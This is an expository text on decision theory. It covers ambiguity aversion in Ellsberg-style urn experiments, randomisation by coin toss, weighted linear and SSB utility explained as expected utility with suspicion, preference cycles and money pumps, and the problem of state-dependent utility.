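Another possible explanation is that people dislike complicated bets. Participants in another group learned that a random draw would choose the urn's contents, with all 101 mixes equally likely. A bet on one ball from that urn wins exactly half the time, yet they valued it less than the simple bet. Those who disliked it most also tended to dislike the unknown urn most, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction for errors in their answers. This figure somewhat overstates the connection, because each measure of dislike is a person's price for the simple bet minus their price for the other bet. Even so, it suggests that dislike of unknown chances is hard to separate from dislike of complicated bets.

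### Tossing a coin between colours

In 1961, Howard Raiffa proposed a way to remove the ambiguity from Ellsberg's bets. Suppose one urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent can bet on white, green or yellow. Applied to these urns, Raiffa's advice is to toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn from the second urn, she has an even chance of having bet on it. So she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is better than the 49% she gets by betting on white.

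Choosing her colour by coin toss also protects her against an offeror who filled the unknown urn to hurt her. It does not protect her if he can swap the ball after learning which colour she has bet on, just as it failed against the referee who could see the woman's ticket. Tossing the coin after the draw prevents this.

Before the coin toss, a maxmin agent values the plan at ½. If the coin lands heads, she has a bet on green, whose worst case may be far below 49%, so she would rather go back to white. Unless someone holds her to the result, she could keep tossing and never settle on a colour. Choosing white therefore violates the maxmin rule only if she can commit to following the coin.

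In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) offered students in California these bets for a $10 prize. Some could also have the experimenters set their bet by a coin toss. A randomly selected student drew the balls and then tossed the coin in front of everyone. Before choosing, some participants watched a video explaining that betting by coin toss wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. Others watched that video and a second one explaining that after the toss they would hold a bet with no known chance of winning. Participants without the coin option learned how to imagine a toss instead.

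| | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Video for the coin | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

Suspicion does little to justify choosing white here, even without the coin option. The experimenters had filled the unknown urn beforehand, another student drew the ball, and the participants could name either colour. As with the two tickets on last night's match, at least one of those bets should have seemed more than 49% likely to win. A participant might refuse both if she thought the experimenters had predicted her choice, like the seller with the two boxes. But the coin removes that worry, and 20 of the 54 people who had the coin option and saw no video still chose white.

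Kuzmics and colleagues interpret the videos as helping people reflect. After both videos, fewer people chose white if they had the coin option (23% instead of 37%, p = 0.057), and more chose it if they didn't, though that increase may have been due to chance. Since the maxmin rule permits white only when there is no coin option, they think reflection moves people towards ambiguity aversion and away from expected utility.

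Jabarian and Lazarus suggest that the videos may instead have shown participants what the experimenters wanted them to do. Kuzmics and colleagues tried to prevent this by having an outsider read the scripts and making the second video counterbalance the first. But without the coin option, 27% chose white after the first video alone and 58% after both. Participants seem to have been responding to whichever arguments they had just heard rather than discovering a settled preference.

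Other experiments with a coin option have produced mixed results. Kuzmics and colleagues report three in which very few people chose the coin. In a fourth, by Aurélien Baillon and others, about half the participants made the Ellsberg choice without randomisation, but only 25 to 29% made it with randomisation.

Draws from the unknown urn can themselves serve as the coin flip. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), participants knew they would see two balls drawn from this urn before betting on a third, with each ball replaced before the next draw. They had to decide beforehand how to bet after each possible pair. Green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green, whatever the mix of colours in the urn. When the two colours differ, someone who bets on green after green then yellow, and on yellow after yellow then green, will therefore win half the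 time. Betting on white in both cases wins only 49% of the time.

Of 27 participants, 17 still chose white in both cases, and one more chose another plan that is worse than some available alternative for almost every mix. When asked what they would have done without the extra draws, 15 of the 17 said they would have bet on white. This suggests that whatever leads people to make the ordinary Ellsberg choice also led them to choose white here, where neither the maxmin rule nor a stacked urn can explain the choice. But the sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would choose one of these inferior plans runs from 46% to 83%. The task is also harder than Ellsberg's.

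### A habit from outside the laboratory

In 2009, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued, like Morris, that people in these cases may be misapplying rules of thumb that serve them well elsewhere. They pointed out that the basic Ellsberg experiments can't distinguish such a mistake from a real preference for known chances.

Dominiak and Duersch reply that these choices need not be mistakes, since an expected-utility maximiser who is playing against the person who filled the urn can make them too. That is a good reply when the filler has something to gain and can affect her chances. It doesn't explain the two-ball bet, where the filler can't lower her chances of winning below those of the known urn. Jabarian and Lazarus infer that people dislike ambiguity in itself, but a misplaced habit would produce the same answers.

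Ambiguity aversion should become less common after an explanation if it is a mistake, but it may persist if it is a taste. The coin experiment offers some support for both views. With the coin option, the share choosing white fell after the videos, but almost a quarter still chose it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also questioned whether ambiguity aversion is rational, because it can lead people to honour sunk costs or avoid free information. The maxmin agent who expects between 20 and 40 black balls shows how the second can happen. Suppose each bet pays $90 and her utility is linear in money. She holds "black or yellow", which is worth $60 to her, and someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow before she makes a final choice. If it is yellow, she wins with either "black or yellow" or "red or yellow". If it isn't, only red and black remain, and she applies the worst-case rule again:

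- Red wins with 30 of the remaining balls, which is at worst 30 out of 70, or 43%.
- Black wins at worst with 20 out of 50, or 40%.

She would therefore switch to "red or yellow", which is worth only $50 to her at the start. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to $10 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. Under expected utility, free information that doesn't affect the outcome never has negative value.

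Sujoy Mukerji and Marciano Siniscalchi published counterarguments in the same year. Siniscalchi argued that such results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown, and need not discredit the theories. The agent can avoid paying by sticking to her original plan, but then she must keep her bet on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, even though the worst-case rule now favours red. Dominiak and Duersch accept that any theory of ambiguity aversion must give up either the principle of carrying out one's earlier plans or the principle of ignoring possibilities that can no longer occur. In an earlier experiment with Jean-Philippe Lefort, they gave participants new information between choices in a version of the urn, and found that the participants' behaviour fitted the second principle better than the first.

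## Weighted linear utility as expected utility with suspicion

Many decision theorists have responded to the Allais choices by accepting the chances that the experimenter announces and looking for a rule other than expected utility to combine them with utilities. Bordley and Hazen (1991), in *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, describe an agent who maximises expected utility but treats the prize attached to a state as information about how likely that state is. When she hears that ticket 40 would win her $1 million, she thinks ticket 40 is a little less likely to come up. Bordley and Hazen show that, under reasonable circumstances, she may act as if she were maximising weighted linear utility or SSB utility, two of the alternative rules.

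### The axiom that weighted linear utility relaxes

Weighted linear utility gives a gamble the value

V = Σ p(x) w(x) u(x) ÷ Σ p(x) w(x),

where w(x) is a positive weight for outcome x. Equal weights give back expected utility.

Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon introduced the rule in 1979. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, explains that it still assumes preferences are transitive and vary continuously with the probabilities, but weakens the independence axiom. In one of his examples, $5,000 has a weight of 4, $3,000 a weight of 3 and $0 a weight of 2. With the utilities he chooses, the agent is indifferent between $3,000 for certain and a ⅔ chance of $5,000. If she will get the option she picks only if a fair coin lands heads, she is choosing between a ½ chance of $3,000 and a ⅓ chance of $5,000. Independence implies that she is still indifferent. Under the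 weighted rule, she values a 31.6% chance of $5,000 as much as the ½ chance of $3,000, so she strictly prefers the ⅓ chance of $5,000.

A weaker form of independence still limits her choices. Suppose she is indifferent between two gambles, and someone mixes the first half and half with a third. There must then be some proportion for mixing the second with the third that makes her indifferent between the two mixtures. This proportion need not be a half, but it must be the same whatever the third gamble is. In Fishburn's example it is about 47%, whether the third gamble pays nothing or $5,000.

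### How suspicion produces the weights

The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s before she hears of the bet, and x(s) the prize that the bet pays in that state. Suppose her chance of being offered this bet when the true state is s is proportional to w(x(s)). By Bayes' theorem,

p(s given the bet) = p(s) w(x(s)) ÷ Σ p(t) w(x(t)),

where the sum runs over all the states t. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the utility of the prize in that state and adding up gives the weighted formula exactly. So the weights measure how strongly each prize is associated with the offer, and only their relative sizes matter.

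The bet with the colleague who might already know the score fits this pattern. The losing outcome has weight 1 and the winning outcome has weight 1 − q, where q is the probability that he knows the score.

The derivation assumes that the offeror's behaviour depends only on what the bet pays in the true state. If he also considers what it would have paid in other states, the weight of a prize changes from bet to bet and the formula no longer holds. The derivation also assumes that the decision maker is equally suspicious of every bet she compares.

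A manipulated outcome can lead to the same formula. Suppose a lottery organiser draws a ticket in private after the agent has chosen her gamble. If the ticket wins her nothing, he announces it. If it wins a prize, he tosses a coin. On heads he announces the ticket, and on tails he puts it back and starts again. He is then twice as likely to announce any given losing ticket as any given winning one, so winning nothing has a weight of 2 and every prize has a weight of 1.

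### The Allais bets with a suspicious draw

Suppose the agent thinks the organiser of the Allais lotteries behaves like this. Her utility is 0 for nothing, 0.87 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million. Option B, with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, is then worth

(0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.87) ÷ (0.10 + 0.89 + 0.01 × 2) = 0.8743 ÷ 1.01 = 0.866.

The same calculation for the other options gives:

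| Option | Value with an honest draw | Value with the suspicious draw |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| B: mostly $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.100 | 0.053 |

If she trusted the draw, she would choose B and D. Suspicion makes her switch from B to A, but she still chooses D, so she makes the popular choices. Under B, the organiser raises her chance of getting nothing from 1% to nearly 2%, which is enough to reverse her narrow preference for B.

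With the same weights, she makes the popular choices if her utility for $1 million is anywhere between about 0.84 and 0.90. The weights are less flexible. An organiser who is worried about his budget should be more reluctant to pay $5 million than $1 million, so $5 million should have a lower weight. But if winning nothing has a weight of 2 and $1 million a weight of 1, the popular choices require a weight above 0.9 on $5 million, whatever her utility for $1 million. If that weight is only ½, the weight on winning nothing must be above 6. The explanation therefore works best for an organiser who dislikes paying out at all but cares little how much he pays.

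This model can't explain the Ellsberg choices without a further change. Each of those bets pays either $100 or nothing, so the weights lower the value of every bet but still rank the bets by their chance of winning. Hazen (1989) shows that a related model with subjective probabilities can represent attitudes to ambiguity. In his account, the ambiguity lies in the agent's uncertainty about the utility she can expect.

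In the earlier example of an experimenter who might know the mix of balls, the agent weights the possible mixes instead of the prizes. She expects fewer black balls when the experimenter offers her a bet on black, and more when he offers her a bet on "red or yellow".

### Beliefs that depend on both options

The weighted formula assigns each option a value that does not depend on the alternative. But an experimenter who offers two options has chosen both, so the agent may learn something from the combination.

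SSB utility allows for this. It replaces the utility of each outcome with a number φ(x, y) for each pair of outcomes, which is positive if she prefers x to y. The name is short for skew-symmetric bilinear. Skew-symmetric means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), so reversing a comparison only changes its sign. Bilinear means that the comparison of two gambles p and q is an average over all the pairs of outcomes they could produce:

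φ(p, q) = Σ Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

She chooses p if this is positive. The rule reduces to expected utility if φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y), and to weighted linear utility if φ(x, y) is always w(x) w(y) [u(x) − u(y)].

Suspicion can produce the more general rule too. Suppose two separate draws settle the two gambles, and the agent's chance of being offered this pair is proportional to W(x, y) when one would pay x and the other y. The order of the two doesn't matter, so W(x, y) = W(y, x). She applies Bayes' theorem once and uses the resulting beliefs to value both gambles. She should choose p if

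Σ Σ p(x) q(y) W(x, y) [u(x) − u(y)]

is positive, which is the SSB rule with φ(x, y) = W(x, y) [u(x) − u(y)].

If one draw settles both options, the result can be different. In the Allais table, A and B differ only on ticket 1, which pays $1 million under A and nothing under B, and on tickets 2–11, which pay $1 million under A and $5 million under B. C and D differ in the same way. If W(x, y) is w(x) w(y), with the weights from before, she prefers A to B because 2 × 0.87 is more than 10 × 0.13, and she prefers C to D for the same reason. A suspicion that the experimenter selected the pair can therefore produce the Allais choices if she imagines two draws, but not if she imagines one. The organiser who redraws after she has chosen can produce them whether she imagines one draw or two.

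### A cycle of preferences

An SSB agent may prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A suspicious agent can also have such a cycle, even if her utility is linear in money. Expected utility with fixed beliefs rules it out.

Suppose Anna, Bella and Cara have run a race. The agent hasn't heard who won and thinks each is equally likely. A man who knows the result has three tickets:

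| Ticket | Anna won | Bella won | Cara won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| B | $100 | $300 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $100 | $300 |

He shows her two tickets and lets her keep one. She believes he enjoys watching people make choices that matter, so she expects him to show the tickets worth $300 and $100 half the time and each of the other two pairs a quarter of the time.

If he shows her A and B, the probability that Anna won rises to ½, and the other two runners have ¼ each. Ticket A is worth $225 to her and B is worth $175, so she takes A. If he shows her B and C, she takes B because Bella is then the most likely winner. If he shows her C and A, she takes C because Cara is. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and each choice maximises her expected winnings given what she learns from the offer.

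The cycle depends on her learning from both tickets together. Nakamura's *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* (2000) shows that a preference satisfying the other SSB axioms has no cycles exactly when it has a weighted representation with no negative weights. His example of a cycle uses negative weights for two of its three gambles. In the simple suspicion model, the weights are proportional to the probability of an offer, so they can't be negative. An agent who judges each option by a fixed set of such weights therefore never has cyclic preferences.

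### Can someone lead her round it at a loss?

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that they make a person exploitable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could start with B, pay a little to swap it for A, pay again to swap A for C, and pay again to swap C for B. She would then have the ticket she started with and less money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Suppose the agent holds ticket B and the man offers her A in exchange for B and $10. She believes he chooses this pair in his usual way, so she accepts. He then offers her C in exchange for A and another $10. This offer is twice as likely if Cara won, but she also remembers the first one. Her probabilities become 0.4 for Anna, 0.2 for Bella and 0.4 for Cara. C is now worth $220 to her and A is worth $200, so she pays again. When he offers B for C, Bella becomes more likely, and each runner's probability returns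 to ⅓. Each ticket is then worth $200, so she refuses to pay a third time.

She has still spent $20 to replace one ticket with another that she now values equally. If the man had always intended to offer all three swaps in this order, she lost the money because she was wrong about how he chose them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) requires that the victim of a money pump knew in advance what decision problem she was facing. If the agent had known that the man would make these three offers whoever won, she would have learned nothing about the race from them and would have kept B for free. By this standard, her cycle alone does not show that she is irrational.

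She would be even harder to exploit if she thought the man was hostile and offered a swap only when he knew it would leave her worse off. Every offer would then be a reason to keep what she has, so he couldn't get her to make even the first trade.

If an agent's cyclic preferences come from her values, none of these offers changes how she compares two tickets. If she considers each swap on its own, she will pay for all three. Fishburn doubts that a sensible person who understood the game would play it, even if her preferences were cyclic. He also points out that she likes some random mixture of the options at least as much as anything else available, and can choose it.

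In one of his examples, an employee prefers a 90% chance of a 6% raise to a 72% chance of an 8% raise. She prefers the 72% chance to a 61% chance of a 10% raise, but she also prefers the 61% chance to the 90% chance. With his numbers, she is indifferent between each of these gambles and a lottery that gives her the first 13% of the time, the second 41% and the third 46%. This gives her a way to choose, but she could still end up paying if she took up each swap separately.

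### Unusual values or suspicious beliefs

Bordley and Hazen conclude that expected utility with suspicion explains at least as many apparent violations of expected utility theory as weighted linear utility, SSB utility and similar models. This is a good reason not to treat the violations as proof that people have unusual values. But it doesn't show that suspicion causes them, since one can use the same mathematics to describe a suspicious agent as having unusual values and no suspicion.

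Some of the suspicious readings are strained. If the employee values each raise in proportion to its size, Fishburn's numbers imply that she treats the offer as evidence against close results, since results two percentage points apart get a weight of 0.6 and results six points apart get a weight of 1. It is hard to see why an employer's offer would be such evidence. More plausibly, she pays little attention to small differences in the raise.

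Other cycles don't involve an uncertain event. In 1954, Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, described by their intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students made cyclic choices, all in the same direction, with each partner better than the next on two of the three qualities. Nobody was offering the students a bet, so suspicion about a bet can't explain the pattern.

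Even when the weighted formula fits someone's choices perfectly, we can't tell from the fit whether she is suspicious. Suppose a second agent facing the Allais bets has a utility of about 0.953 for $1 million, instead of the suspicious agent's 0.87, and weights of 2 for nothing, 2.74 for $1 million and 3 for $5 million. She ranks every gamble on these prizes exactly as the suspicious agent does, but her weights increase with the prize. If the weights are interpreted as beliefs, she expects the draw to favour her, and her greater caution about money offsets this optimism.

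A step in one of Nakamura's proofs explains why the two agents agree. If we add k·w(x)u(x) to each weight w(x), with the same constant k for every x, and adjust the utilities to keep each product w(x)u(x) the same, no choice changes as long as the weights stay positive. To tell suspicion from optimism, an observer therefore needs a way to find out the agent's utilities other than from these choices.

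### Evidence that could tell them apart

One source of such evidence is a gamble whose chances the agent trusts. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2016) shows that an agent whose probability for a state depends on the prizes at stake can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so her choices among bets look ordinary.

Suppose a woman would pay at most $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the home team won. She may think the home team had an even chance of winning and have a utility equal to the square root of the money she receives. Or her utility may be linear in money, and she may think the chance is only ¼ when $100 depends on it. Both explanations could fit all her choices among bets on that match, if in the second her probability changes with the prizes in the right way.

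Dillenberger and colleagues propose comparing such bets with lotteries whose chances are known, assuming she values money the same way in both. If she would also pay only $25 for a chance to win $100 on a toss of her own coin, she is cautious about money. If she would pay $50, she has doubts about the match or the person selling the ticket. For the Allais bets, which already have stated chances, the comparison has to be with a draw she conducts herself.

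Changing who offers the bets would give more direct evidence of whether the weights come from suspicion or from the agent's values. If a public random draw selects the bets and the agent draws the winning ticket, weights that came from suspicion should become equal, while weights that reflect her values should stay the same. An observer could also compare one draw with two in the Allais bets, or offer the three swaps in turn and see whether she stops paying.

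The simple suspicion model can also fail by its own standards. Fishburn describes a person who is indifferent between getting nothing and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. She is also indifferent between an even chance of winning $2,000 or getting nothing and an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000. And she is indifferent between an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing and a 70% chance of losing $1,000 with a 30% chance of winning $2,000.

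He finds these judgments reasonable, but no set of weights fits them all. The second judgment implies that the weight on getting nothing is two-thirds of the average weight on the win and the loss, and the third implies it is one and a half times that average. If suspicion explains her answers, her suspicion must change from one bet to the next.

Experiments have tested the weighted formula more widely, with mixed results. Weighted utility keeps the straight indifference curves of expected utility (Chew and Epstein 1989), so someone who is indifferent between two gambles should also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which one she gets. Fishburn reports that experiments by Chew and William Waller supported the pattern of choices that the weighted formula usually predicts, but that Mark Machina cited evidence of frequent violations of the straight-line assumption.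 Those violations count equally against weighted values and against the simple form of suspicion that reproduces them.

Even if the weights persist when the agent trusts the offer, they may not reflect unusual values. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, derive weighted linear utility from correlations between the risks in one decision and the agent's other risks. People usually ignore these correlations and consider one decision at a time. As a result, someone who satisfies Savage's axioms for her life as a whole can appear to follow a nonlinear rule in the single decision that an observer sees. For example, an airline employee who bets on her employer's profits may lose the bet in the same year that she loses her job. Her answer might change if the bet were on an airline she doesn't work for, but not if someone else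 offered her the same bet.

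## Why choices among bets do not separate probability from utility

The airline employee would need money more in a year when her employer makes a loss, because she might lose her job. Suppose a man offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the airline made a profit this year, and she will pay at most $45 for it. She may think a loss is slightly more likely than a profit. Or she may think a profit is fairly likely, but not want to risk being $45 poorer when she has no salary. In that case her utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same prize is worth more to her in some states than in others. An observer can't tell which explanation is right by offering her more bets on the airline.

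### Changing the probabilities without changing any choice

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, with a probability P(s) for each state and a utility u(x) for each prize. Take any other probabilities Q(s) that are zero in the same states as P. In each of the other states, replace her utility with

v(s, x) = [P(s) ÷ Q(s)] × u(x).

Multiplying by Q(s) gives Q(s)v(s, x) = P(s)u(x) for every prize. In the zero-probability states both products are zero. So for every act f,

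Σ Q(s) v(s, f(s)) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)).

Each act keeps its value, so the agent ranks the acts in the same order as before. Her choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, and many different combinations of probability and utility give the same product. Suppose one woman thinks the airline has a 60% chance of a profit and values a dollar at one unit whether it makes a profit or a loss. Another thinks profit and loss are equally likely, but values a dollar at 1.2 units after a profit and 0.8 after a loss. Both value a ticket that pays $100 after a profit at 60 units and one that pays $100 after a loss at 40, and they agree about every other bet on the airline.

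*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives this proof and points out that the second description satisfies all of Savage's axioms because the preferences are the same. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds the same problem in a model where utility can also depend on what would have happened under a different decision.

### Dollars and yen

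Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a well-known example in 1990. A dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, each paying $1 in a different state. If her utility is linear in dollars and a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she gives each state a probability of ⅓.

In yen, the same tickets pay ¥100 in the first state, ¥125 in the second and ¥150 in the third. An observer who assumes that a yen has the same value in every state will explain her indifference by 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃. Since the probabilities sum to 1, he gets a different answer:

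| Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 15/37, or about 0.41 |
| 125 | 1/3 | 12/37, or about 0.32 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 10/37, or about 0.27 |

The agent is coherent, and nobody can exploit her by switching currencies. At her yen rates, ¥1,500 is a fair price for a ticket that pays ¥3,700 in the first state, where ¥3,700 is worth $37. If she pays for the ticket once the state is known, it costs her $15, $12 or $10, depending on the state. With a probability of ⅓ for each state, the expected payoff and the expected cost are both 37/3 dollars, so the ticket is also fair at her dollar rates.

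The two currencies can't both have a constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) show why in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*. In their example, a dollar will be worth €0.75 in one state and €0.65 in the other, and the agent gives each state a probability of ½. On average a dollar is worth €0.70, so if both currencies had a constant value, she would be indifferent between $1 and €0.70. She would then be indifferent between $1 for certain and an act that pays $1 in the first state and €0.70 in the second. But she should prefer that act, because €0.70 is worth more than a dollar in the second state.

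They also prove that for any prize better than nothing in every state, exactly one set of probabilities gives that prize a constant value. To find those probabilities, one multiplies each state's original probability by the prize's value there, then rescales the results to sum to one. Forgetting this adjustment when changing currency can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, action *a* costs 0.5 units of a currency in one state and 2 in the other, and action *b* costs 1 in both. If the states are equally likely, *b* has the lower average cost (1 against 1.25).

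The costs can also be stated in a second currency, one unit of which is worth half a unit of the first currency in the first state and 2 units in the second. Action *a* then costs 1 in both states, and *b* costs 2 in the first state and 0.5 in the second. A statistician who still gives each state a probability of ½ would switch to *a*, although neither action has changed. The right probabilities for the new currency are 0.2 and 0.8, which give *b* an average cost of 0.8 and make it the better choice again.

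### What the axioms leave open

Savage inferred people's beliefs from which events they prefer to bet on. If an agent would rather win $100 on event A than on event B, she thinks A is more likely. This inference needs two axioms. She must rank prizes the same way in every event that matters to her choices, and her preference for betting on A rather than B must not depend on the prize.

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation in 1963 by letting the prize in each state be a lottery with known chances. They required the agent to rank these lotteries the same way in every state that matters. Her utilities in different states can then differ only in zero point and unit size. If the unit is the same size in every state, any remaining difference between states must be a difference in probability, so only one set of probabilities is possible.

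The axiom doesn't imply that the unit of utility is the same size in every state, because doubling all of a person's utilities in one state leaves her ranking of the lotteries in that state unchanged. The theorists therefore have to assume that value is constant across states, and no choice can confirm or refute that assumption.

In a letter to Savage, Aumann described a Mr Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon, and that his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. If she lives, his utility for $x is x. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change this:

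| If she dies, Mr Smith | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability of her death | Result of offering him bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √x | 1/2 | His answers are inconsistent |
| Renounces wealth | −x | 1/3 | He seems to think her death less likely than an impossible event |
| Stops caring about anything | Constant | 1/2 | He seems certain she will live |
| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | He seems to give her death a probability of 1/3 |

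In the first two cases, his choices violate one of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist can see that something is wrong. For example, suppose the cautious Mr Smith can bet either on his wife's death or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. When the prize is $100, he prefers the bet on the event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. When the prize is $9, he prefers the bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. In the last two cases he satisfies every axiom, and the decision theorist tells his wife that her chances are better than he believes. Baccelli concludes that if an event affects someone's choices, that person must give it a positive probability, but that nothing more follows about the person's beliefs.

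Savage replied that the prizes should be described more fully, for example as "$50 and his wife has died". Baccelli objects that this creates impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and his wife has survived" even if she dies. Describing prizes this way also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists need that concept to explain why a person's health can change what money is worth to her.

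Ramsey's method has the same problem. It needs a proposition that the agent thinks has an even chance of being true. One way to find one is to look for a proposition where she doesn't mind whether she gets the better prize if it is true or if it is false. But she would be just as indifferent if she thought the proposition had a probability of ⅓ and prizes were worth twice as much to her if it was true. Even if she doesn't care whether the proposition is true, a prize may not be worth the same to her in both cases.

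### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of small worlds. Nobody can list everything that might affect a decision, so people reason about a simplified world. In the employee's small world, the airline makes a profit or a loss, and the prizes are sums of money. But in a more detailed description, a sum of money is not a final outcome, because its value depends on what else happens to her.

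Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the airline made a profit. She has a 10% chance of losing her job after a profit and a 60% chance after a loss. An extra dollar is worth 1 unit to her if she keeps her job and 3 if she loses it. On average, a dollar is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 units after a profit and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 units after a loss. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 for a profit and 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 for a loss. An observer who treats money as the final outcome will infer that her probability for a profit is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.88) = 0.45.

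This is state-dependent utility again, because the value of a dollar varies between the states of the small world, each of which contains a different mixture of the larger world's possibilities. Her bets on profits satisfy Savage's axioms, so the observer can't tell from them that 0.45 is wrong. Savage thought that people were unlikely to be misled in this way in practice, but he had no workable test for it. Including her job in the description corrects the error only if money has a constant value once her job is included, and the observer can't establish that from bets either.

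### Three explanations of one price

Suspicion could also explain the employee's $45 limit. Each of the following three agents would be indifferent between buying the $100 ticket for $45 and refusing it.

The first person thinks the probability of a profit is 0.45 and values money equally in both states. Her expected gain is 0.45 × $55 = $24.75, which equals her expected loss of 0.55 × $45 = $24.75.

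The second thinks a profit has a probability of 0.6, but a dollar is worth 6/11 as much to her after a profit as after a loss. If losing $45 lowers her utility by 45 units, winning $55 raises it by 30. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 30 = 18 units, and her expected loss is 0.4 × 45 = 18 units.

The third also thought a profit had a probability of 0.6 before the offer, and money was worth the same to her in both states. But she gave a probability of 5/11 to the seller having seen the accounts, in which case he would offer the ticket only after a loss. Out of 110 such situations, the airline makes a profit in 66 and a loss in 44. The seller knows the result in 50 of them, and makes no offer in the 30 of those with a profit. That leaves 80 offers, of which 36 follow a profit, so her probability of a profit after the offer is 36/80, or 0.45.

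The second and third agents have the same price because the discount on money and the suspicion affect the odds in the same way. For any price,

odds implied by the price = prior odds × relative value of money × likelihood ratio of the offer.

Here the prior odds of a profit are 3/2 and the price implies odds of 9/11, so the other two terms must multiply to 6/11. Both terms can also be less than 1. If a dollar is worth ¾ as much after a profit and the chance of an informed seller is 3/11, the product is ¾ × 8/11, or 6/11.

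Asking for a selling price may help to identify the third agent. If she thinks an informed man would offer to buy a ticket from her only after a profit, she will want at least $73 for it, while the other two will sell for $45. But this test fails if the man making the offer lets her choose whether to buy or sell and she thinks an informed man would give her that choice only after a loss, because her probability of a profit is then 0.45 either way. If someone who clearly knows nothing about the airline made the offer, she would pay up to $60. The first two agents would still pay $45, and changing who makes the offer cannot distinguish them from each other.

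### Asking about imaginary chances

To separate the first two agents, an observer needs to learn what money is worth to them in each state without relying on the agents' own probabilities. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes using, in addition to an agent's actual preferences, the preferences she would have if the states had specified probabilities. The two sets of preferences must be consistent with each other.

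For example, the observer could ask the employee to imagine that a fair coin decides whether the airline makes a profit. Suppose she would then be indifferent between receiving $110 after a profit and $60 after a loss. Since the chances are equal, a dollar after a profit must be worth 6/11 of a dollar after a loss. In her actual bets, with a fair price of $45, she is indifferent between $110 after a profit and $90 after a loss. If money had the same relative value in the imagined case as in the actual one, the difference between $60 and $90 must come from her beliefs, so her odds for a profit are 90 to 60, which is a probability of 0.6.

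This assumes that she really adopts the imaginary chances. Another agent might believe 0.45 and value money equally in both states. When told that profit and loss are equally likely, she might reason as if the odds were 6 to 11, and she would then give the same answers. Baccelli reports a proof that answers about bets with the same imaginary chances can't determine an agent's beliefs uniquely, even if the observer repeats the questions with many different chances.

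Karni and Schmeidler solved this with lotteries in which an auxiliary random experiment determines both the state and the prize. One lottery might give a 30% chance that the airline makes a profit and the agent receives $100, and a 70% chance that it makes a loss and she receives nothing. She compares this lottery with others, including some with a different chance of a profit.

If her preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, they determine her utility for every combination of state and prize, apart from a common unit and zero point. The agent who shifted the odds would violate the axioms, because her values would follow the weighted linear formula instead. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises this result and requires that, within each state, the agent's preferences among ordinary acts agree with her preferences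 among these lotteries.

This method can reveal the beliefs of three of the four Mr Smiths. The exception is the one who stops caring about anything if his wife dies, because he would also be indifferent to money in every lottery where she dies. From that indifference, the decision theorist at least learns that this Mr Smith's refusal to bet on her death is not evidence of how likely he thinks it is.

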